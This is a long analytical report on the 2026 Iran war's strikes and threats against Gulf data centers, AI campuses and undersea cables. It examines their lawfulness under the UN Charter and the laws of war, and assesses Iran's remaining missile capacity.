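Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force against another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The defender may use only force that is necessary and proportionate to stop the attack.

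In Just Security's *Aggression by the United States and Israel, Misdirected Self-Defense by Iran* (2026), Adil Haque calls the American and Israeli attack of 28 February a manifest violation of the UN Charter because Iran was neither attacking nor about to attack. The United States claimed self-defense in its own letter to the Security Council, citing the danger from Iran's nuclear program. Khachatryan rejects that argument in *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) and concludes that Iran's immediate response against Israeli military sites and American forces initially fell within Article 51's right of self-defense.

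Iran made a broader claim in its letter to the Council, which declared "all bases, facilities, and assets of the hostile forces in the region" to be legitimate military objectives, as Haque quotes it. Iranian officials also said that any territory or airspace "utilized to support aggressors" was a legitimate target, according to Redaelli and Bultrini (2026), in *Gulf States and Iran*. Even the letter's wording covers only the assets of hostile forces. A commercial data center would count only if those forces were using it, and Iran has not shown that they were.

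The Gulf states replied that they had stayed out of the war. The UAE said it would not let anyone use its airspace, territory or waters for military action against Iran, or provide logistical support for such action. *The U.S.-Iran War* (Kudrin, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia had told Iran much the same a month before the war, and that Kuwait made a similar statement. The Gulf states also cited the attacks on civilian infrastructure as evidence that Iran was targeting them as states, not merely as hosts of American forces.

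What Iran could lawfully do depends on what each host state did. Redaelli and Bultrini work through four possibilities:

| What the host state did | What Iran could lawfully do in response |
|---|---|
| Closed the bases to American forces | Use no force on its territory |
| Let American forces use the bases for transit, fuel or supplies | Demand an end to it, claim compensation and take non-military countermeasures |
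| Let American forces launch attacks from the bases | Strike those bases, as far as necessary to end their part in the attack |
| Took part in the attacks with its own forces | Use force in self-defense against the host state itself |

It is unclear which row fits the UAE or Bahrain. In early March, Haque thought the Gulf states had apparently not allowed attacks from their soil. Redaelli and Bultrini wrote in May that public information did not always show where each American strike began, but did show that the hosts served as forward operating hubs. The choice of row makes little difference for Amazon. Redaelli and Bultrini say that even if American aircraft took off from a base in the UAE, attacks on other infrastructure there would have to pass a much more demanding test. Iran would still have to show that a particular data center was a military objective even if Emirati forces joined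 in.

Iran itself once argued for a narrow view of self-defense, telling the International Court of Justice in 1993 that attacking an aggressor's bases "in a quite different part of the world" would be illegitimate. Haque quotes this against Iran's strikes on American bases, but the argument applies even more strongly to strikes on a company's servers.

Marko Milanovic argued that Iran's strikes on American bases in the Gulf were neither necessary nor proportionate, largely because American forces had mostly not used the bases to attack Iran. Some lawyers defend the strikes. Anthony (2026), in *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence*, answers that host states often sign away much of their control over a base, so an attack on it may be an attack on the United States as much as on the host. That is reasonable for Al Udeid, the main American air base in Qatar, but it doesn't apply to Amazon,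 which runs an ordinary business under local law and has no sovereign rights over its sites. Khachatryan, who accepts Iran's initial right of self-defense, calls its strikes on places like an Abu Dhabi gas complex and a Dubai hotel "indefensible" as defensive measures.

Iran could also argue from the older law of neutrality. Under some military manuals, a country at war may use force on neutral territory to stop its enemy from operating there if the neutral state cannot or will not do so. But Kudrin notes that the UN Charter takes precedence over earlier treaties and that, according to Britain's military manual, it has largely superseded the traditional rules. Even under those rules, the force has to end the enemy's operations, and burning down a cloud data center would not stop aircraft from taking off.

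### The Security Council's answer

On 11 March, the day Tasnim published its list, the UN Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Russia abstaining, to condemn Iran's attacks on Jordan and the six Gulf Arab states. *Resolution 2817 (2026)* calls the attacks a breach of international law and demands that Iran end both the attacks and its threats to neighboring states. It deplores the targeting of airports, energy installations and "critical civilian infrastructure" but does not mention data centers. It contains no sanctions or other means of enforcement.

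The resolution does not mention the American and Israeli attack on Iran. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "blatant misuse" of the Council (The Times of Israel, *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states*, 2026). Qatar's ambassador welcomed it as a rejection of "unlawful and unprovoked aggression" (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Qatar Permanent Representative to UN*, 2026). Khachatryan thinks Iran's complaint was sound and blames the American veto for the omission. *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that nobody can judge a use of force without considering the force that preceded it.

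These are serious criticisms of how the Council treated Iran's attacks on American bases. They matter less for the strikes on Amazon, because being attacked does not entitle a state to hit uninvolved civilian property in a third country. All the later strikes on Amazon's operations in Bahrain came after the Council had told Iran to stop attacking Bahrain.

### What counts as a military objective

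The laws of war bind all sides equally, whoever started the fighting, according to an expert guide in Just Security. Klonowska and Schmitt write in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, also in Just Security, that Iran's bombardment itself began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain. The laws of war therefore applied to the strikes on Amazon's data centers even if neither country had joined the American campaign.

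The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The UAE and Bahrain have joined it, but Iran, Israel and the United States have not. Those three must instead follow customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally observe them as law. The Protocol's core targeting rules are also customary law, so whether a state has joined matters only for some rules outside that core, mainly those on reprisals.

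Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it meets both parts of a test:

- It contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time.

Any object that is not a military objective is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it. "Use" refers to what an object does now, and "purpose" to what its owners or the enemy intend to do with it. A data center is rarely military by nature, so its status usually depends on its use or purpose.

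Klonowska and Schmitt think the threshold for an effective contribution to military action is fairly low. A data center that stores military intelligence or runs military AI would meet it, but one that holds only personnel records for the US Army's civilian park rangers would not. The contribution has to come from the building itself, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a lawful target.

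The requirement of a definite military advantage is harder to meet, because the advantage has to be concrete and perceptible. Frightening investors, which several analysts think was Iran's real aim, does not qualify. The United States takes a broader view than most countries and treats as lawful targets some economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it. The servers behind a delivery app would be hard to justify as a target even under that view.

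An attacker in doubt about whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. This is a particular problem for Iran because its own media said it hit the Bahrain site "to identify" the role of such centers. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to establish a building's role before bombing it.

### Proportionality, precautions and warnings

An attack on a military objective is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This test depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee, so Amazon's announcement in September that it could not restore some customers' data does not by itself show that the March strikes were disproportionate.

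Much of the harm from a cloud outage may not count when judging whether an attack was proportionate. Klonowska and Schmitt write that trouble reaching a bank account is only an inconvenience unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. A loss of critical medical services would count if it affected people's health. Lawyers have not settled whether disabling a system without physically damaging it counts as harm. The best-documented disruptions in March, to banks, payments and ride-hailing, affected a great many people but would mostly carry little weight.

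Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, give the indirect effects much more weight. They note that hospitals, water supplies, transport and electricity may depend on software running in a data center. Damage to such systems could also violate the ban on attacking things civilians need to survive. Their argument would be strongest against an attacker who knew which services a building supported, but cloud companies seldom publish this information.

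The attacker must also take every feasible precaution to spare civilians. That means checking the target and choosing the weapon, timing and method that will harm them least. If Iran could have cut off a military customer by hacking, or by hitting one separate hall, it would have had to consider doing so.

An attacker must also give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, although a warning does not make a civilian office a lawful target. No public record shows a specific warning before the first strikes on Amazon. On 31 March the IRGC told employees of 18 companies to leave their workplaces, but Amazon was not among them, and the strike on the Batelco site came hours before the stated start time. A threat against the premises of 18 companies across an entire region is also too vague for most people to know whether they are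 in danger.

The defending side also has a duty to keep its military systems away from civilian ones where feasible, for example by using separate buildings or not sharing servers with hospitals and banks. Moffet and Travers compare putting military computing in a civilian data center to building a munitions factory in a residential area. If American or Gulf forces did use Amazon's ordinary data centers for operations, they may have broken this rule, but Iran would still have had to obey the rules on attack.

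### Could Iran call the strikes reprisals?

A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act that a state uses to make its enemy obey the laws of war again. The Protocol bans reprisals against civilian objects, but it does not bind Iran, and states disagree about whether customary law contains the same ban. An article in Just Security argues that customary law now prohibits targeting civilians in reprisal and that the United States should acknowledge this.

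Iran's strikes would probably not qualify as lawful reprisals even if customary law allowed some. A reprisal must respond to a serious violation, be a last resort, be proportionate and target the state responsible. Iran was retaliating for what it said the United States and Israel had done, but the buildings were in the UAE and Bahrain, and many of the people who lost service lived there. The IRGC's promise to destroy company premises "in exchange for every assassination" also sounds more like punishment than a last attempt to restore respect for the law.

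The Charter is stricter still because, as Khachatryan notes, it prohibits armed reprisals, meaning force that answers a completed wrong instead of stopping an attack in progress. In July, Iran could reply that it was still defending itself because American bombing was continuing almost every night. But that argument would again justify force against the United States, not against a telecommunications company's building in Bahrain.

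### Buildings and data with two uses

The law has no separate category for dual-use facilities, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Under the prevailing view, a whole building becomes a military objective once its military use meets the two-part test.

The disagreement is over whether damage to the civilian part of a data center counts when weighing proportionality. Suppose nine halls serve shops and banks and one serves an air force. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel would not count damage to the nine civilian halls, at least if an attacker could not hit the military hall alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organization that promotes the laws of war, would count it. The American view would therefore have made Iran's strikes easier to defend, if Iran could have shown any military use.

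Moffet and Travers go further and argue that a physical attack on a mixed data center may be indiscriminate even when its military use is certain, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They cite the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how the law applies to cyber operations. It treats an attack on a mostly civilian data center as unlawful when a more focused cyber weapon could reach the military servers. That reasoning depends on the attacker having such a weapon, and Iran might say it had no way to break into Amazon's systems.

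Experts also disagree about how backup copies affect the military advantage of an attack. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one copy of military data still offers a definite advantage, though a small one that could justify only slight civilian harm. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, write in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that if the same information exists in several places, destroying one server might not offer enough advantage to make it a lawful target. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says that backups should not affect the assessment of military advantage. The question matters a great deal for AWS because it designed its cloud regions to keep copies in several availability zones.

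Governments also disagree about whether data is an "object" under the laws of war. If it is, an attacker has to count the destruction of civilian records as damage to civilian property. Otherwise, only the physical equipment and the consequences for people count. In July, UNIDIR (2026) reported that states still had no common position after more than a decade of talks.

The dispute matters most for hacking, which can erase data without breaking anything. A drone that sets fire to servers damages objects on either view. But a server is easier to replace than the only copy of a company's accounts, so counting data as an object could greatly increase the civilian harm weighed against the military advantage. It could also make military data a possible target in its own right.

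### Applying the tests to three kinds of target

| Target | Status on the public facts | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| An AWS data center serving banks and possibly a military customer | Civilian | Reliable information, before the strike, that this building was running intelligence, command or targeting work for an enemy force |
| A company's sales office | Civilian | Military use of the premises, such as staff there operating a targeting system |
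| An unfinished AI campus | Probably civilian | Firm evidence of planned military use, soon enough to give Iran a definite advantage |

#### The AWS data center

A possible military customer is not enough to make a data center a lawful target. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute told The Intercept that the legal test applies to a specific facility at a specific moment. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law, told the same outlet that a data center serving mainly military purposes can be targeted, including one that supports the Pentagon's joint cloud contract. The known sites reserved for that contract's work are in the United States, so this argument does not apply to data centers in the Gulf.

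The kind of work a data center does matters as much as who the customer is. Hosting a contractor's payroll would be a very weak reason to attack it. Iran would have a much better case if Bahrain's armed forces used the data center to run their air defenses, because those forces were an enemy for this purpose once the bombardment had begun. The data center could then be a military objective even though Iran had no right under the UN Charter to use force in Bahrain. Iran would still have to weigh the damage to the other customers, at least in the ICRC's view.

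The July strikes are harder to justify than those in March, because disabling servers in a region that was already offline offers little military advantage. Iran would need to show that other equipment in the buildings it hit was still helping enemy forces. The July strikes probably did less new harm to civilians, though, because fewer of them were relying on the sites by then.

#### The sales office

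This is the clearest case. A sales team's desks contribute nothing to military action, whatever the company does for the Pentagon.

Engineering offices, such as Palantir's in Tel Aviv, might be military objectives if employees there were running or adjusting targeting software for current operations. A contract, a visit from officers or general research would not be enough. UNIDIR also asks whether technicians who keep military systems working could lose their own protection from attack by taking a direct part in the fighting. Receptionists and sales staff would remain protected even if a few technicians lost their protection.

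#### The unfinished AI campus

A building site has no current military use, so the argument is about its "purpose", meaning its intended future use. Klonowska and Schmitt require near certainty that armed forces will use the facility. Alcala and Nasu, by contrast, write that a data center could become a target before any military use, and that a contract for military use of its equipment can be enough to show the enemy's intent. They also suggest that exceptionally powerful computers could qualify as targets because of their capabilities.

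That last idea, taken alone, would put nearly every large AI campus in the world at risk. But Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that such sites are targets, and they still require that an attack offer a definite military advantage. If an army could get the same computing power elsewhere, even a very valuable machine might not qualify as a target.

The lawfulness of attacking Stargate UAE would therefore depend heavily on whether a contract reserved capacity for American or Emirati forces, and on when the halls were due to open. Delaying a hall that was about to start military work could offer a definite advantage, but the advantage of delaying one due years later is only speculative. OpenAI's fame and the presence of Nvidia's chips are not evidence of military plans. An attack on a campus that was not yet operating might do little harm to internet users, but it could kill construction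 workers, and Iran would have to weigh those expected deaths against the military advantage.

### How far the scholars disagree

On 12 March, Moffet and Travers wrote that Iran's strikes were "likely war crimes". Klonowska and Schmitt, writing the same day, were more cautious. They concluded that the strikes were illegal unless enemy forces were using the data centers or were almost certain to use them, but said there was too little public information for a definitive judgment, even if the sites were military objectives. Buzatu likewise thought there was a serious case for targeting a data center that sustained military AI, but found that the public record did not show that the AWS sites did so.

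They agree that evidence is missing and differ mainly over how much to infer from its absence. Calling the strikes unlawful seems justified, because an attacker must have good grounds before it fires and Iran has never published any. Calling them war crimes requires more, since a prosecutor would have to prove what the people who ordered the strikes knew and intended. The claim that Iran wanted to "identify" the data centers' role would be damaging evidence, but it came from Iranian media, not from the order itself.

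SMEX takes the firmest position, that data centers should not be lawful targets at all. Such a policy would protect many people, but current law does not go that far, because a data center used to direct air strikes can meet the two-part test just as a command bunker can.

### American and Israeli strikes in Iran

The same tests apply to the American and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran, which Moffet and Travers date to 5 March. They found too little information to say whether the strikes were war crimes, though they warned that such attacks risk being indiscriminate. The data center reportedly linked to the IRGC may have been a better military target than Amazon's sites, because the IRGC was doing much of the fighting. But the IRGC also has large business interests, so the attackers still needed to know what the servers were used for.

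The strike on Bank Sepah raises a similar problem. Paying soldiers helps an army in the long run, but delaying their salaries seldom has an immediate effect on the fighting. Under the usual reading of the two-part test, payroll work alone would probably not make the bank a military objective. The strike is easier to defend under the broader American view of economic targets, and evidence that the building also handled military communications or security would strengthen the case much more. The attackers would still have had to consider the harm to employees inside and to the bank's ordinary customers. Iran cannot consistently call the bank a civilian institution while treating any military data on Amazon's servers as grounds for attack.

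The rule on "purpose" also applies to the American bombing of the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. The United States would need evidence that the plant was going to serve Iran's military, just as Iran would need similar evidence about an unfinished AI campus.

Both governments have also threatened civilian infrastructure in retaliation. On 22 July, the speaker of Iran's parliament wrote that "no infrastructure will be safe" if Iran's own security was not ensured. The next day, Trump said the United States would destroy a bridge or power plant each time Iran fired on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Human Rights Watch (2026) considered such threats by both sides a violation of the laws of war. A bridge that carries troops or a data center that directs missiles may be a lawful target, but only because of its own contribution to the fighting, not because the enemy attacked a ship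 or a bank.

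## What did Iran threaten in October and November 2026?

In October and November 2026, Iranian officials threatened to attack American data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables in the Gulf if the war resumed. Most of the threats came from Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. On 30 November, he told CNN that hitting the AI data centers would cause an economic crisis worse than that of 1929. He meant sites in the Middle East, although TMZ reported a threat to data centers in the United States.

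The table lists the officials' threats. Their conditions are similar but not identical.

| Date | Speaker | Reported by | Threatened targets | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Rezaei | IRNA | "Cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" | Intense fighting breaks out again |
| 12 October | Rezaei | Press TV | American data centers, AI sites and cables in the region | The United States attacks again |
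| 21 October | Yadollah Javani, an IRGC political official | Reuters | Seven internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz | Attacks on Iranian infrastructure |
| 23 October | Two unnamed security officials | Reuters | Undersea cables and military bases | The United States and Israel attack again |
| 30 November | Rezaei | CNN | AI data centers that American companies are building in the region | Trump restarts the war |

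### Rezaei's warnings in October

In June, when Rezaei was still military adviser to the Supreme Leader, he warned that the United States would "enter into a dark corridor" if it resumed fighting (Pleitgen and Otto, *Iran supreme leader’s adviser says talks deadlocked over $24 billion*). He became secretary of the council in August. Later that month he promised on state television to retaliate "in a seismic manner" if Trump acted, and said Iran would target oil-shipping routes that bypass Hormuz, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026). By October he was also threatening digital infrastructure.

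The threat of 11 October came alongside comments about the peace talks. Rezaei called the latest American response "insufficient" and said Iran had stopped replying. He said Washington had to clarify some points, and that it had accepted some of Iran's seven conditions for ending the war but its position on others was unclear. The Associated Press report in Fortune quotes the threat against cables and data centers but does not identify specific sites.

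Press TV published its interview the next day with a headline that Iran would target American "tech assets" across West Asia "if attacked again". Radio Free Europe's Armenian service, Azatutyun, gave the condition as Washington restarting the war (*Իրանը կոչնչացնի ԱՄՆ տվյալների կենտրոններն ու մալուխները Ծոցում, եթե պատերազմը վերսկսվի. Ռեզաի*). The Associated Press does not say where Rezaei made the remarks that IRNA carried. They may have come from the same interview, in which case he made one threat that weekend and state media publicized it twice.

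The difference between "attacked again" and "intense fighting" matters because American forces were still carrying out what they called limited or defensive strikes in the autumn. Press TV's "attacked again" would literally cover those strikes, but Iran is not known to have answered them by attacking data centers, so IRNA's "intense fighting" fits Iran's conduct better. Ackerman (2026), in *Iran To Trump*, a newsletter sharply critical of the war, also suspects that Rezaei meant heavier bombing than the American strikes then under way on Iran's Qeshm Island.

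On 14 October Press TV followed up with its feature on America's supposed $2 trillion "digital footprint" in the region. In its summary, the broadcaster warned that "further US aggression" could endanger data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables. It cited only "billions in investments" there, which is much more defensible than the $2 trillion in the headline. The feature gave Rezaei's warning more publicity, but it was a state broadcaster's program and not a new official threat.

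### The plans to attack undersea cables

On 21 October, Yadollah Javani, the IRGC's deputy head of political affairs, said Iran could target seven major undersea cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz if its infrastructure came under attack. Undersea cables are fiber-optic lines that carry around 99% of global internet traffic, according to a UN agency. Neither of the main target lists from the spring included them.

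Two days later Reuters reported that Tehran had drawn up detailed plans to target cables in the Gulf, citing two senior Iranian security officials who spoke on condition of anonymity. The Jerusalem Post published the full Reuters report as *Iran plans attacks on Gulf undersea internet cables*. Reuters did not say which organization the officials worked for, so the report does not show that the plans came from the IRGC or Rezaei's council.

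One of the officials said that if Iran were attacked there would be "no more red lines", and that undersea cables and military bases, "including covert ones", would be targets. The official also said Iran had full access to the cables and could easily destroy them. One of the two officials said Iran would try to prevent repairs so that the disruption would last longer.

The plans may be detailed, but the officials shared little of them and did not say exactly how or where Iran would attack. Armed forces prepare for many operations they never carry out, so the report could be accurate even if nobody in Tehran had decided to cut a cable. The officials also had a reason to exaggerate, because a threat can deter an attack only if the other side hears about it.

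The second official said Gulf states "should hold Washington, not Tehran, responsible" for any damage to the cables, and so conceded that the attacks would hurt the Gulf states. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that Tehran wanted Gulf governments and company executives to worry about their investments and put pressure on Trump.

Javani's condition may be the easiest to meet. The American bombing in July hit bridges and other infrastructure, so a similar campaign would satisfy it even if both governments avoided calling it a new war. Reuters noted that Tehran had not publicly indicated any plan to target cables in the Red Sea, which carry more international traffic than those in the strait.

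On 27 October, accounts linked to Iran circulated an AI-generated video as part of the same wave of threats. The video is much weaker evidence than the statements by Rezaei and Javani, because the accounts may not be official and AI-generated images don't show that a military plan exists.

### The CNN interview of 30 November

Rezaei gave CNN's Frederik Pleitgen what Ackerman calls his first interview with Western media since becoming security chief. He wore an IRGC uniform, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran’s top security official threatens ‘economic crisis’ if US restarts war*, although he had stopped commanding the force in 1997.

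He threatened to attack if Trump restarted the war. "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers," he said, as quoted in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026). He meant the data centers that American companies were building in the region to support investment in AI.

Rezaei then predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century" in the United States, worse than the one that followed the Wall Street crash of 1929. He said the American capital market would suffer "a massive collapse" and that no family's investments would escape. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) noted that Rezaei gave no evidence that Iran could cause destruction on that scale.

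Asked whether Iran would attack American territory, he replied that it did not need to, because data centers, communications infrastructure and oil companies important to the American economy "are located in our region". This was the context for the line that many outlets quoted: "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet."

Rezaei also said Iran had identified a list of American economic targets in the region, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026). It is unclear whether he meant a new list or the companies and sites that Tasnim and the IRGC had named in March.

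Much of the interview was about the blockade and the talks. Rezaei said Iran had prepared to break the American naval blockade and had begun using ways "to go through it". According to Ackerman, Rezaei spoke mostly about overland trade through Central Asia and domestic trade, not about attacking American ships. Ackerman thought the part about domestic trade sounded like bluster.

Rezaei explained why he had not answered a letter from Vice President JD Vance, who had led the American side at the talks in Islamabad. He said Vance had signed the June agreement, but Trump had disregarded the signature and abandoned the deal. Rezaei wanted Trump to build confidence before any new negotiations, and he called Iran's seven conditions "the least of our conditions".

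Iran has not published the seven conditions. Ackerman says that people generally understand them to be:

- an end to sanctions
- an end to the blockade
- some Iranian control over the Strait of Hormuz
- compensation for war damage
- an end to the wider regional war, including Israel's part in it
- the release of frozen Iranian assets
- a guarantee against further attacks

### Did Rezaei threaten data centers in the United States?

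The data centers Iran threatened were in the Middle East. i24NEWS describes them as sites that American companies are building there. Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) also locates them in the region and mentions the UAE and Saudi Arabia as places where American firms have such sites. TMZ's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens To Attack A.I. Data Centers* (2026) placed them "in the United States", but Rezaei's answer about American territory rules that out.

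The mistake is easy to make because "US data centers" can mean data centers that American companies own or data centers in the United States. Newsweek, which published Cook's article, may have added to the confusion by illustrating it with a photograph of a data center under construction in California.

Rezaei did not name a company or a campus in the passages that news outlets quoted. Stargate UAE fits his description well, but so would other American AI projects in the Gulf.

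### What changed since the spring?

The spring threats came from a news agency, the IRGC and a military spokesman. Rezaei is more senior, as secretary of Iran's top security body. According to Newpost's *Ιράν* (2026), a Greek account of the interview, he commanded the IRGC for 16 years, advised the Supreme Leader, served as a vice president under Ebrahim Raisi and ran for president four times without winning. Newpost adds that CNN describes him as a pragmatic hardliner.

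Rezaei's threat came from a higher rank than the IRGC's threat of 31 March but was no more specific. The IRGC named 18 companies and gave the hour from which it would act, while Rezaei gave no date and, as far as his quoted remarks show, named no company. He also does not command the missiles. His statements are better evidence that Iran's leadership had considered attacking these sites than that the IRGC had been ordered to attack them.

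Iran's list of targets grew, though by less than some coverage implied. The military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari had already threatened an AI campus, Stargate UAE, on 3 April. That threat depended on American attacks on Iran's power plants and, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), its desalination facilities, whereas Rezaei's threat in November depended on any return to war. The bigger addition was cables, which serve everyone who uses the region's networks, so attacking them would be even harder to present as retaliation against particular American companies.

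The largest change was in Iran's stated reason for targeting American companies. In the spring and summer, the IRGC said it was attacking Amazon because the company helped American forces or took part in assassinations. In the widely quoted parts of the CNN interview, Rezaei threatened the data centers because Americans had money invested in them, and did not claim that they had any military role.

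His argument starts with AI, which has driven much of the growth in American share prices and corporate investment, as Stephen N R explains. American companies have committed billions of dollars to AI infrastructure in the Gulf, and destroying some of it would make investors doubt that the rest was safe or would ever pay off. They would then sell technology shares, and the losses would reach ordinary families through their savings and pensions. The early steps of this argument are much more plausible than the last ones, partly because most of America's AI industry does not depend on the Gulf.

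Iran had long used the Strait of Hormuz to put economic pressure on other countries, mainly by threatening the oil supply. Threatening AI campuses could give it a second way to do so. A half-built campus supplies nothing that anyone would miss immediately, unlike oil, where a shortage raises prices within days. But the campus's value depends on what investors expect it to earn, and a credible threat can lower those expectations before Iran fires anything.

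Analysts such as Sam Winter-Levy had suspected an economic motive since the spring, and in November Rezaei openly stated much of it. His statement helps explain the threat, but it also makes the threat harder to defend legally, because causing stock market losses is not the definite military advantage that a lawful attack requires.

According to 文 (2026), in *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Andreas Krieg, a security specialist at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that Rezaei had defined a new class of strategic infrastructure that ties the Gulf states' plans to diversify their economies to American technological power. Krieg thought Iran also meant the warning for the governments of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, because it wanted them to persuade the United States not to attack again. Vatanka had told Reuters much the same about the cable threats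 a month earlier.

The choice of outlets supports that reading. Rezaei spoke to Iran's English-language broadcaster and then to CNN, and the unnamed officials spoke to an international news agency. All three outlets are good ways to reach foreign governments and investors.

### The talks, the blockade and Israel

The October threats came after Iran's September proposal for a quick agreement failed. Attacks on ships in the strait also increased after the proposal failed. In the statement containing his first warning, Rezaei also said Iran was no longer replying to Washington.

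Vance's letter, which the press was reporting by 29 October, did not change that. International Business Times' *JD Vance Reportedly Sent Iran a Letter With the Key Issue* (2026) says that Vance considered "discussions on the nuclear issue" necessary for any negotiations to end the war. The cable threats came from 21 to 23 October, so they may have been an attempt to gain leverage while both sides were still exchanging messages. They could also have been a genuine warning, since Reuters reported that Iran's leaders were convinced they would have to answer a new American campaign more forcefully than before.

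By late November, Iran was under heavier economic pressure. Newpost says the United States had reimposed the blockade about four months earlier, when Iran already had a currency crisis and record inflation. Iran could do little to hurt the American economy through ordinary trade, so threatening American investments in the Gulf was one of the few ways it could claim to impose a comparable cost.

The blockade, which Rezaei already regards as an act of war, also makes his condition less clear than it looks. Newpost notes that the war could start again if Iranian ships tried to break through and American forces fired on them. Washington would probably blame Iran for restarting it, while Rezaei could blame Trump and say that the data centers were now targets. The day before CNN published the interview, American forces struck an unmanned Iranian vessel that they said was laying mines in the strait.

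It is also unclear what Iran would do if Israel attacked alone. In late November Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was seeking American approval for a strike on Iran, according to a secondhand account of an Associated Press report. Netanyahu reportedly said Israel could act alone but wanted American help against Iranian retaliation. The threat conveyed to CNN was about Trump restarting the war. The officials who spoke to Reuters mentioned both countries, and Ackerman presumes that Israeli bombing would count too. If American forces helped shoot down Iranian missiles, Tehran could easily say the United States had joined in.

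On 29 November, Trump told Axios that there should be no new attack on Iran until Israel had a stable new government, and denied giving Israel a green light. CNN published its interview with Rezaei the next day, but he may have recorded it earlier, so he was not necessarily responding to Trump. Trump's statement was also not firm evidence that the danger had passed. Axios pointed out that the day before the February attack, Trump had said he was undecided when he had already given the order.

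### How Washington, the Gulf states and the companies responded

Few official responses are known. The US State Department did not respond when Reuters asked about the cable plans in October, and Gulf states made no immediate comment. Iran's Foreign Ministry did not respond either, so it neither confirmed nor disowned the two officials' statements.

i24NEWS, Cook and The Jerusalem Post quoted no reply from the White House, any Gulf government or any technology company in their reports on the CNN interview. All three reports appeared on the day of the interview, and Cook's was a short breaking-news item, so they may have missed later replies. Trump spoke to Axios before the interview was published, and his remarks were about Israel's plans, not data centers.

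Some governments and companies were making relevant decisions without answering Rezaei directly. Reuters reported that the war had led the UAE to consider splitting its planned AI campus into dispersed, better-protected sites, according to 文. Microsoft had promised in September to invest more than $10 billion in the Middle East by 2030. The UAE report concerns the war as a whole, and Microsoft's promise predates Rezaei's warnings, so neither shows how the autumn threats affected anyone's plans.

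Some Americans treated the threat as a joke. Landymore describes many social media posts inviting Iran to bomb data centers in the posters' own towns, although Rezaei had not threatened those sites. Viral posts are a poor guide to public opinion, but these reflected real hostility to the industry. In the November elections, voters had approved all but one of 41 local measures to restrict AI data centers. Rezaei evidently expected Americans to fear for their investments in AI, but some of those who replied would have welcomed fewer data centers.

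## How much damage could Iran do, and how have companies and governments prepared?

If the war resumed, Iran could probably disable several more Gulf data centers. It still has well over a thousand ballistic missiles and possibly thousands of drones, and even good air defenses let some through. It almost certainly could not destroy the region's digital infrastructure as a whole, or wreck the American economy by bombing AI sites. Since March the UAE has been redesigning its largest AI project to withstand attack, while most of the big projects in the region have continued.

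### What got through the UAE's defenses

The UAE said its forces had destroyed 551 Iranian ballistic missiles, 2,265 drones and 29 cruise missiles by 10 May. Those totals leave out the weapons it didn't destroy, but an earlier Emirati statement also included the number detected. By 2 March, the UAE said it had detected 174 ballistic missiles and shot down 161, while the other 13 fell into the sea. It had also detected 689 drones and shot down 645.

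About 6% of the drones, or 44, got past the defenses in the first three days. Two AWS data centers in the UAE took direct hits around that time. If the same share got through later, roughly 150 drones would have done so by May. This estimate is rough because the rate may have changed and the figures are the government's own. ACLED counted only 47 attacks on non-military infrastructure in the UAE before the April ceasefire, but that doesn't contradict the estimate, since one attack may involve several drones and Iran also fired at military bases.

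Debris from interceptions adds to the damage, and a few hits can do lasting harm. Emirates Global Aluminium said restoring full production at its Abu Dhabi smelter, which Iran struck in late March, could take a year.

Stopping 94% of drones is a good result for a city, because most of those that get through will hit something replaceable. It is less reassuring for a cloud region, since losing two buildings crippled most of Amazon's UAE region. The Emirati figures are also a poor guide to the danger in Bahrain, where all the confirmed strikes on data centers since early March took place.

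### What Iran has left

Two estimates of Iran's missile stocks appeared within a week in November. Israel National News' *Iran still has 1,700 ballistic missiles, produces 50 monthly* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report on one of them, a Western intelligence assessment that put the stockpile at 1,700 or more and production at about 50 a month, half the prewar rate. American officials had repeatedly said that the bombing had badly weakened both.

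American intelligence estimated that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). The headline gives only the top of the range, and officials said they had low confidence in the estimate. i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026), which covers the same estimate, adds that Iran is rebuilding its stocks despite damage to its factories.

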